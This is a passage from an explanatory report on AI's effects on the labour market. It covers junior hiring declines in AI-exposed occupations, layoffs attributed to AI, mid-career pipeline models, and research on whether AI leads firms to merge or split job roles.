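| | High-paid | Middle-paid | Low-paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A before | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
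| Firm A after | 70 | 37 | 13 | 120 |
| Firm B before and after | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of both firms before | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Share of both firms after | 40.9% | 35.0% | 24.1% | 100% |

High-paid workers fall from 60% to 58.3% of Firm A's workforce, but rise from 40% to 40.9% of all workers because Firm A, which employs most of them, has grown. If Firm A had changed its mix of jobs in the same way but grown by less than about 9%, the high-paid share of all workers would have fallen too. Middle-paid workers become a larger share of Firm A's workforce, but not of all workers.

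The outcome is worse for middle-paid workers if Firm A grows by taking Firm B's customers. Suppose Firm B shrinks to 80 workers with the same mix of jobs. Total employment stays at 200, but the number of middle-paid workers falls from 70 to 69, and their share falls to 34.5%. A study of Firm A alone would show seven new middle-paid jobs. The Ramp results have the same problem, since heavy AI spenders could have grown partly at their competitors' expense.

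The actual effects were modest. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. Food preparation and serving also lost share, though AI could do little of that work, because restaurants and similar employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. Exposure to AI accounted for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares changed.

Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to apply to generative AI, but growth at adopting firms may protect clerks less than it protected analysts. In May 2022, the largest employers of American office support workers included local government (950,000), banks and other lenders (880,000), and doctors' offices (770,000). Finance is among the heaviest users of AI, and a bank can win more customers. But a town hall doesn't gain residents by processing permits faster, so time saved there is more likely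 to mean fewer clerks.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies increasingly name AI when they announce job cuts. SIEPR cites a June 2026 report in Outlook Business that AI had become the most common stated reason. It also cites sceptics in the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described some technology companies' explanations as "AI-washing", and the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI an excuse for badly overstaffed firms. Both men have a financial interest in AI's reputation, but executives also have a reason to blame new technology rather than their own hiring mistakes.

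Many firms over-hired during the pandemic. Suppose a software company grew from 1,000 employees to 1,500 when its sales justified only 1,200. It would eventually have cut about 300 jobs with or without AI. Other firms need money to invest in AI. If a company wants an extra $100 million a year for data centres, it can free up that money by cutting 500 employees who cost $200,000 each, even if AI does none of their work. AI is part of the reason for those layoffs, but the layoffs aren't evidence that AI can replace the workers.

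These explanations lead to different predictions. If AI has replaced people, the cuts should fall on jobs whose tasks it now does, output should not fall, and the firm should not need to refill those jobs later. Cuts to correct over-hiring should be largest where staff numbers grew most, including in jobs that AI barely affects. Cuts to raise cash should come as investment spending rises. Layoff announcements rarely include enough detail to test these predictions, and more than one explanation can apply to the same layoff.

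Unemployment figures are a better test of layoffs than of slow attrition, because people who lose a job and look for another are still counted under their old occupation. Unemployment has risen similarly among the most and least exposed workers, which is evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI. The announced job cuts are also small compared with middle-wage employment. A cut of 10,000 jobs makes headlines, but it would be less than 0.1% of American office support jobs even if all of them were clerical.

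SIEPR reports that human resources executives see more effect from combining roles and from not hiring for work that AI can do. An employer that leaves a bookkeeping job unfilled doesn't have to announce it.

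## Are junior workers losing jobs to AI, and what would that do to mid-career jobs?

Since late 2022, young Americans have found it harder to get jobs in occupations exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, especially since 2024. Most young workers already in these occupations have kept their jobs, and experienced workers in them have fared much better. But today's beginners would normally fill mid-career jobs in ten years, so a lasting fall in hiring them could lead to fewer mid-career workers. This is an inference, because the beginners whom firms didn't hire would still be in their twenties. In this section, the "middle" means mid-career jobs, whatever they pay.

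### The payroll evidence

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed panel of its client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure ratings and tracked employment in each age group from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

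Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three by June 2026. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 89, so employment was about 19% below that level. This gap between the two groups is much larger than the actual fall because nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

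The exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group at the start, so their losses cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth elsewhere added back about 4%, leaving a fall of 2%. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Over the whole period, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so mid-career jobs at these firms have not yet declined.

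The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell among young workers in general, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Routine jobs in France also shrank because fewer people entered them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a Californian study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

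The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured using records of Claude conversations. When an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and under 2 points for older workers. Where people used AI to complement their own work, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

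### What happened at firms that adopted AI

ADP's records don't identify the firms, so they can't show which ones use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used firms' job advertisements to identify which had adopted AI. The May 2026 version of the paper combines nearly 200 million advertisements with the online résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms.

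The researchers looked for vacancies for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work. They searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", found about 603,000 advertisements, and used a language model to classify them, which labeled about 132,000 as real integrator jobs. They counted any firm that had posted at least one integrator vacancy as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up fewer than 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

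Junior employment followed the same path at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to. Hosseini and Lichtinger count everyone from associate level up as senior, so this group includes mid-career workers as well as executives.

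Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than expected from the comparison. They made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25% than the roughly 80% Hosseini and Lichtinger report. Hosseini and Lichtinger divide the fall by an average of 5.1 junior hires that appears to cover all firms, and adopters are much larger than the average firm. Fewer juniors also left adopters, which offset about 25% of the lost hires.

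The decline began in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, since hiring less now is cheaper than dismissing people later. They can't test this directly. If firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

A second comparison is more convincing because it measures time from each firm's first advertisement for an AI integrator. Junior employment at adopters showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after two years. But a firm that recruits an AI integrator may also be reorganising in other ways.

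### Why a tool that helps novices can reduce demand for them

These results may be consistent with the call-centre experiment, in which an AI assistant helped novices most. Experiments usually give people the same tasks with and without AI, but firms can also take tasks away from juniors.

Suppose a firm's output is fixed and it has ten juniors, four who check documents and six who draft reports. AI takes over the checking, so the firm no longer needs the four checkers. It also lets each remaining junior draft 25% more, so 4.8 can do the work of six. With AI, juniors also take over some work from seniors, enough to occupy one junior. The firm now needs 5.8 juniors instead of ten, even though each is more productive.

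Hosseini and Lichtinger checked job advertisements for the first and last of these effects. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements relative to other firms, though this result is only marginally significant. Senior advertisements showed no such decline. They found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs, the only effect in the example that creates work for beginners.

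### Did AI cause the fall in hiring?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, put most of the blame on higher interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in AI's reputation. They found that online vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, just as the US central bank began raising rates. They argue that information, finance and professional services are especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with under 2% in the least exposed.

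They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a bias against the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 22-to-25 group falls from 400 to 300, because 100 people turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 26-to-30 group stays at 500, because it loses 100 people and gains 100. The youngest group shrinks by 25% even though firms treated all ages alike. Junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a shift in demand towards experienced workers.

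Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which people age out of the youngest group did not change enough to explain the gap. They also find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. On interest rates, they point out that many of the most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Their measure of rate sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested AI adopters directly and found that these firms had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021.

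The table shows how the payroll result changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other differences between occupations. It compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, so the first figure differs slightly from the headline 19%.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
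| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. But remote work explains little in the payroll data. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

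Controlling for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether the smaller estimate is more accurate. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimate would be more accurate. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in formal education, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The more exposed occupations are also hard to compare with the least exposed fifth, where no occupation has more than 35% graduates among its workers.

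Part of the decline reversed a pandemic boom. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its earlier level by November 2022. The other 17 came later and continued after interest rates had peaked, so neither the boom nor the rate rises can easily explain them.

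National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The survey's estimate is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree most for education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did better than their peers in the survey but worse at ADP's clients. The survey's weights changed in 2024, which may explain some of the difference. ADP's large corporate clients may also be unusual, and some young people may have found work at firms outside the ADP records.

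Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within each US state using government employment records, which don't depend on who uses ADP. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped immediately. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker estimates that interest rates might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, and also finds some evidence that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate (hires divided by employment) had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes this to the fall in employment.

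The early timing remains a problem for the AI explanation, because few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within months. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that other causes probably contributed to the early decline. When they allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the gap became clear only in 2024. In the August revision, these estimates were sensitive to how they prepared the data. SIEPR also considers an AI effect more plausible from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

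Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. In Denmark, the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young Americans with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. General weakness in the job market therefore explains some of young workers' difficulties, but it doesn't explain why the gap between exposed and other occupations kept widening.

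### Why experience may protect workers

One explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. A new accountant knows the rules for valuing inventory, while an experienced one also knows which client tends to overvalue it and how to raise the matter without losing the client. AI can apply the rules but may lack the information the experienced accountant relies on.

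Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on how much they rely on codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. The first pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, but the second still is. The evidence is therefore stronger for a link between tacit knowledge and growing demand for experienced workers than for the claim that codified knowledge is what holds back the young.

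Experienced workers may also be safe simply because they already have jobs. If firms adjust by hiring less, job seekers suffer, whatever their experience. Junior and senior vacancies fell in parallel, which supports this explanation. However, starting pay in jobs exposed to AI rose slightly faster for older recruits, which suggests that employers do value their experience. The distinction matters for mid-career workers because those protected only by having a job lose that protection if they lose the job.

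Experience seems to protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers as old as 30. Tacit knowledge may not protect workers permanently. Language models learn from examples, so firms that record how their best staff handle difficult cases could eventually give an AI system some of that knowledge.

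### When would mid-career posts go unfilled?

No study has yet observed what happens to mid-career jobs after a long fall in junior hiring, but the effect would depend on how many beginners firms hire, how many of them stay, and how long they remain in mid-career jobs. Suppose a firm hires 100 beginners a year. Half leave within five years, and the other 50 move into mid-career jobs, where they stay for ten years. The firm therefore has 50 × 10 = 500 mid-career workers.

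Now suppose the firm cuts junior hiring by a fifth, to 80 a year. The number of mid-career workers doesn't change for the first five years, because everyone who moves up joined before the cut. From the sixth year, 40 people move up each year while 50 still leave. The number of mid-career workers falls to 450 after ten years and settles at 400 after fifteen, leaving 100 posts empty if the firm still needs 500.

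The firm could respond in several ways.

| Response to the cut in entry | People entering mid-career posts each year | Mid-career workers in the long run | Empty posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| Train beginners in four years instead of five | 40 | 440 | 60 |
| Keep and promote 50 of every 80 beginners | 50 | 500 | 0 |
| Hire ten experienced outsiders a year | 50 | 500 | 0 |
| Use AI to reduce the posts needed to 400 | 40 | 400 | 0 |

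Faster training helps less than keeping more beginners. People reach the middle a year earlier and spend eleven years there instead of ten, but the firm still trains only 40 a year. To keep more beginners, the firm would have to lose 30 of every 80 instead of 50 of every 100. Junior separations have fallen at AI adopters, which is a move in that direction.

Hiring from outside can solve the problem for one firm but not for a whole occupation. If every bank cuts its trainee analysts and then recruits experienced ones from other banks, the vacancies move from bank to bank and pay rises. The number of experienced analysts grows only if people come from other occupations, from abroad or from employers that still train beginners.

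The first and last rows have the same number of mid-career workers, but for different reasons. In the first row, employers are short of experienced people, so mid-career pay should rise and posts should stay vacant for longer. In the last row, AI has also taken over some mid-career work, which would put downward pressure on pay. If the firm needed only 300 mid-career workers, it would have room for 30 of the 40 people ready to move up each year.

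The cut of a fifth is only an illustration. The 19% payroll gap measures employment among young people, which can differ from yearly hiring, and it applies only to occupations exposed to AI. Some people who would have become programmers will instead build careers in growing occupations, so the economy as a whole could lose far fewer mid-career workers than programming does.

It will also take years to find out, because someone who would have started work at 22 in 2023 won't turn 35 until 2036. The first place to look is among workers in their late twenties. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew about 5 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second sample of firms, the difference was about 7 points and unlikely to be due to chance. The gap could have arisen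 because smaller groups of beginners have grown older, or because demand for people in their late twenties has weakened.

### Will firms start training again?

If experienced workers became scarce, firms would have a reason to hire more beginners. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model a firm shaped like a pyramid, with more juniors than people above them. When AI makes workers more productive, the firm freezes junior hiring and temporarily looks more like a diamond, with a wide middle and a narrow base. It eventually returns to a pyramid, though it may swing between the two shapes first. When AI makes people learn faster, the shift to a diamond can be permanent. A lasting fall in junior hiring therefore need not mean fewer mid-career jobs, because a firm whose beginners learn quickly may need fewer of them for each person in the middle.

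Training also has to be profitable for the firm. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once trained. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that firms get around this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. For instance, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

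Suppose a trainee costs a firm $150,000 a year, including supervision, and brings in $160,000. If AI does the simpler work and the trainee brings in only $110,000, the firm loses $40,000 a year. It could accept this loss if it expected to recover the money later, but the trainee may leave first. The trainee could in principle pay for the training instead. However, *Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, builds on a model that assumes beginners have no savings and can't make a binding promise to pay later.

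AI can also make training more valuable by raising an expert's output. "It's a race between the two," Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026). In the model in *Training in the Age of AI*, careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI if a fully trained worker produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the whole career unprofitable.

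For example, a fully trained lawyer might produce $300,000 of work a year, and a novice who can just outperform AI might produce $100,000. The ratio is 3, so training still pays. If AI improves until a novice needs to produce $150,000 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2, and the career is at risk unless AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to more than about $408,000. Nobody has yet measured this ratio for real occupations. Under the model, though, a shortage of mid-career workers might not correct itself in occupations where AI is already nearly as productive as a fully trained person but firms still need some people who are better.

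## When does AI merge several roles into one?

Firms have more reason to merge roles when AI makes one task so quick that a worker can take it on alongside another, while passing work to a colleague remains slow. If AI also makes it much easier to pass work on, firms may divide jobs instead. It is unclear from theory which effect is stronger. There is evidence that people attempt a wider range of tasks with AI, but not yet that many firms have merged jobs. This section covers roles ranging from middle-wage clerical jobs to well-paid software jobs. Whether firms merge layers of management is a separate question.

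### Why jobs combine several tasks

A worker who does only one task gets good at it, and the firm can hire someone who has only the skill that task requires. But each time work passes between workers, the firm loses time and information, which is the hand-off cost. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating workers limits how far firms can specialise. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor who wipes the board. A lower-paid worker could do it, but finding one mid-lecture would cost more than the professor's time.

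Some tasks also belong together because doing one makes a person better at the other. *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that this is why "coder" and "debugger" aren't separate jobs. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code but the programmer needs six hours to debug it because it's unfamiliar, the firm saves two hours instead of four.

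Automation can also narrow a job, because handing work to a machine may take less coordination than handing it to a colleague. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and collect payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer over payments. The experiment supported the prediction that automating one task leads workers to put more effort into the other.

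### How AI chains work

Demirer and colleagues model production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to produce anything. A data scientist might define a business question, find the data, analyse them, draft a report and present it. The data scientist can do each step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row while the worker checks only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. If AI finds the data, analyses them and drafts the report, the data scientist's five steps become three tasks: defining the question, checking the report and presenting it.

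AI sometimes fails, and the worker then has to try again. The worker's average time on a chain is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Here *t* is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the final result once, and each *q* is the probability that AI gets one step right. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, the three steps have these times, in arbitrary units:

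| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Average time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, it gives AI only the third, and the total time is 35.4. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. AI does the second step even though a person is almost twice as fast at it, because doing it by hand would interrupt the chain. This result assumes the worker can detect an early mistake by checking only the final output, which is optimistic for a report, since a report can read well and still use the wrong data.

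The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a workflow has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The firm uses AI for both suitable steps if they are next to each other, but uses no AI if the suitable and unsuitable steps alternate. An exposure score that counts tasks would be the same in both cases.

Demirer and colleagues find in Anthropic's usage records that AI does neighbouring steps together more often than would happen by chance, and that it does a smaller share of the work where suitable steps are scattered. For the O\*NET occupations, a language model supplied the order of the steps, but the results were similar for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. This is evidence that people use AI for chains of consecutive steps, but the study doesn't test whether firms then change how they divide work into jobs.

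### One number can turn a merger into a split

In the short run, a firm in the model keeps its existing jobs and wages and decides only where to use AI. In the long run it can also choose which tasks to put in each job. The labour cost of a job, per unit of output, is

(pay for all the skills the job requires) × (time for its tasks + time to hand the work on).

A broad job is expensive because the firm always pays for every skill, even though the worker uses only some at any moment. Narrow jobs avoid this waste but add hand-offs between workers.

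Suppose an insurer handles each claim in three tasks. AI then takes over the letter, from looking up the policy wording to drafting the text, and a worker checks only the finished version.

| Task | Hourly pay for the skill | Time per claim | Time to hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | $20 | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Assessing the claim | $40 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Writing the decision letter without AI | $20 | 60 minutes | None |
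| Checking the letter with AI | $15 | 6 minutes | None |

The assessor's hand-off is long because whoever handles the letter has to understand why the insurer is paying only part of a claim. The next table compares the labour cost per claim with three separate jobs and with assessment and letters merged into one.

| | Three separate jobs | Assessment and letters merged |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $82.00 | $112.00 |
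| With AI, 30-minute hand-off | $63.50 | $55.00 |
| With AI, 12-minute hand-off | $51.50 | $55.00 |

Before AI, the insurer keeps the jobs separate, because one worker who did both would cost $60 an hour even while writing letters. With AI, merging wastes only $11.50 of skill per claim, because the worker's letter-checking skill goes unused for half an hour ($7.50) and the assessment skill for six minutes ($4). That is less than the $20 hand-off that merging removes, so the insurer merges the two jobs.

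If AI also summarises the assessor's reasons and nothing else changes, the hand-off takes 12 minutes and costs $8. This is less than the $11.50 that merging wastes, so the insurer splits the job again. Splitting is cheaper whenever the hand-off takes less than about 17 minutes. The other arrangements, which merge document collection with assessment or combine all three tasks, cost more than $100 in every case.

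AI can also split a job by reducing the skill it requires. In a three-task example from Demirer and colleagues, a firm starts with the first two tasks combined in one job, which brings the total cost to 18, compared with 18.5 for three separate jobs. The first task requires a skill of 3 and has a long hand-off. If AI cut that skill to 1 and nothing else changed, the firm would pay the worker much less during the hand-off. Three separate jobs would then cost 10.5, compared with 11 for the merged arrangement.

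Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI could lead firms either to merge roles or to split them. Easier and shorter tasks reduce the skill that a broad job leaves idle, which favours merging. But lower-paid workers and quicker hand-offs make it cheaper to divide work, which favours splitting. Predicting the result for a real firm would require measuring how much time and skill AI removes from each task and how much coordination remains. In their model, improvements in AI may also have little effect until they cross a threshold, when the firm reorganises abruptly. A lack of merged jobs today is therefore weak evidence about what better AI would do.

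### Context and expertise

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, focuses on the time the next worker needs to reconstruct what has already happened. In this model, automation splits a job when the machine has a standard interface that someone can use without knowing the case. Automation can widen a job that ranks below the top in expertise when operating the machine requires context that the job holder already has. AI that reduces the loss of context can also change job boundaries, even if it automates nothing.

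Gans also assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task, while Demirer and colleagues add up the pay for all its skills. Under Gans's assumption, the merged worker in the insurance example would earn $40 an hour instead of $55, and the merged job would cost $24 per claim. Separate assessment and letter-checking jobs would cost $29.50 even with the short hand-off, so the insurer would keep the jobs merged. Real skills often overlap, so the cost of a broad job probably lies between what these two assumptions imply.

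Gans finds that a firm may keep its most expert job intact and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task, a result especially relevant to middle-wage jobs. In the insurance example, handling a claim still involves letters, but the assessor takes over what is left of the letter-writer's work, and the firm no longer has a separate $20-an-hour job for writing them.

Changes in job boundaries can also mislead researchers who study pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans showed that researchers can get even the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong if they assume that jobs still contain the same tasks. A skill that hardly affected pay before could become the main thing an employer pays for.

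### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) classifies jobs by how hard it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, the firm can easily give one task to AI and leave a person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks are hard to separate, so AI helps the worker but doesn't replace them.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano describes three things that strengthen the bundle of tasks in a job. The firm may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need. Doing one task may improve another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. Or a client may need one person to take responsibility for the result. An accountant who signs an audit is legally liable for it, while a bookkeeping clerk's entries are easier to separate from the rest of the work. If this is right, middle-wage clerical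 jobs are more vulnerable than related professional jobs.

Garicano uses travel agents as an example of a weak bundle being split up. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the automation of the weak part of the job, but average pay would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

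It is harder to tell in advance which bundles are strong. Garicano describes a customer service company in Hangzhou that has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, because a routine call can turn delicate and switching between AI and a person is costly. Yet customer service employment has fallen in the United States, perhaps partly because of offshoring. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he acknowledged a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

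### People use AI for other occupations' tasks

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, looks for signs that workers are already crossing job boundaries. It samples more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans in eight occupational groups, such as sales, finance and engineering. A classifier matched each message to an O\*NET work activity and compared it with the sender's stated occupation.

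| Type of task in the message | Share of all work messages | Share excluding generic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as writing an email | 61.5% | – |
| Typical of the sender's own occupation | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Typical of another occupation | 16.8% | 43.5% |

The headline figure of 43.5% therefore applies to fewer than two fifths of the messages. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, 77% of those from customer service staff and 75% of those from designers crossed into another occupation. Among moderate users, 18.9% of all messages crossed over in workspaces with two to five seats, compared with 16.3% in workspaces with more than 100. This may be because people in small teams have no specialist to ask.

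People may also ask for more help with unfamiliar work. A designer might ask ChatGPT mostly about spreadsheets and contracts, even if those take up only an hour a week. Chin and Richmond counted messages, so they can't tell how much working time the tasks took, whether anyone used the answers, or whether a specialist later checked them. They also don't know what the same people would have done without AI. A salesperson who analyses customer data with ChatGPT may be doing work that an analyst would otherwise have done, or work that nobody would have done.

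### Unusual combinations in freelance projects

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, examines what clients ask one freelancer to do. It compares ordinary job posts with "AI-related" ones, in which clients ask for AI skills, require AI tools or want AI output improved.

AI-related posts contain only slightly more tasks on average than other posts (3.35 compared with 3.19), but they differ more in which tasks they combine. Task pairs that appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI make up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in others. Nearly all of these unusual pairs join two tasks that were each already common, but most combine an AI task with a traditional one, such as generating video with AI and adding motion graphics. When both tasks are traditional, only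 2% to 3% of pairs are unusual, depending on the definition of an AI task. This is weak evidence that AI has led clients to combine traditional tasks in new ways.

Fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same category and month. Clients offer only about 1.5% more per hour for AI-related work, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts work about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore probably pay mostly for more work rather than for scarcer workers.

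These comparisons don't show that AI caused the differences. A client who wants a chatbot connected to a company's software may have a bigger project than one who wants a logo. Upwork's records also don't show whether the client would otherwise have hired two freelancers. And a firm can combine tasks in a one-month contract without changing any employee's role. OpenAI's message data and Upwork's posts both cover requests for work, so neither can show whether a firm has replaced two jobs with one.

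### Software teams and the "full stack builder"

On software teams, a product manager traditionally decides what to build, a designer plans how it will look and work, and an engineer writes the code. LinkedIn has combined these three roles into one it calls the "full stack builder".

The theory explains why this could save money. Each feature passes between several people, and an engineer may build the wrong thing if a product manager's instructions are unclear. If AI can produce a working version from a description, the product manager can test it without waiting for the engineer. But somebody still has to judge whether the code is safe and easy to maintain. If that takes an experienced engineer, the merged role requires both sets of skills and may cost more than two separate jobs.

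In OpenAI's data, engineering tasks spread to other occupations much more than design tasks do. They make up an average of 7.4% of messages from people in other fields, compared with 1.7% for design tasks. This fits a future in which product managers and designers take on some coding, though it could also mean that people find ChatGPT more useful for code than for visual design. In Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, an intern at a technology company says product managers now have to learn AI coding tools and submit code themselves, though this is one person's account of one company.

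Vacancy counts are an unreliable test of whether roles have merged, and job descriptions are more informative than job titles. Published counts of product-manager vacancies conflict, and even an accurate count could mislead. If a firm renames its product managers "builders", the count falls although the work continues. A firm could also keep the title and add coding to the job, which would merge the roles without changing the count.

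The skills in AI-related vacancies are becoming similar mainly within technical work. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026) examined AI-related vacancies in ten countries and found that about three quarters to four fifths were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The most exposed jobs required many of the same skills, such as Python, SQL and data analysis, but this overlap did not extend to the wider labour market. The researchers selected the vacancies by searching for terms related to AI and data analysis, which explains some of the similarity.

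### Merged roles in Chinese job advertisements

Researchers at ShanghaiTech University make a much broader claim about merged roles, based on 743 million Chinese recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era*. The university's press release, Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But 'Job Disappearance' Is False Proposition* (2026), describes about 21 million "composite" positions, or 18.6% of recruitment since late 2023. In these jobs, one person handles a process from the original request to checking and reporting the result. The fastest-growing combination is manufacturing process improvement and quality control.

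The 21 million figure is probably not a count of jobs. If 21 million is 18.6% of the total, the total is about 113 million, which is far below the number of recruitment records but close to the 116 million distinct job descriptions in the data. An employer can advertise one vacancy many times, or use one description for many vacancies. The fastest-growing combination appeared just over 170,000 times, less than 1% of the composite positions.

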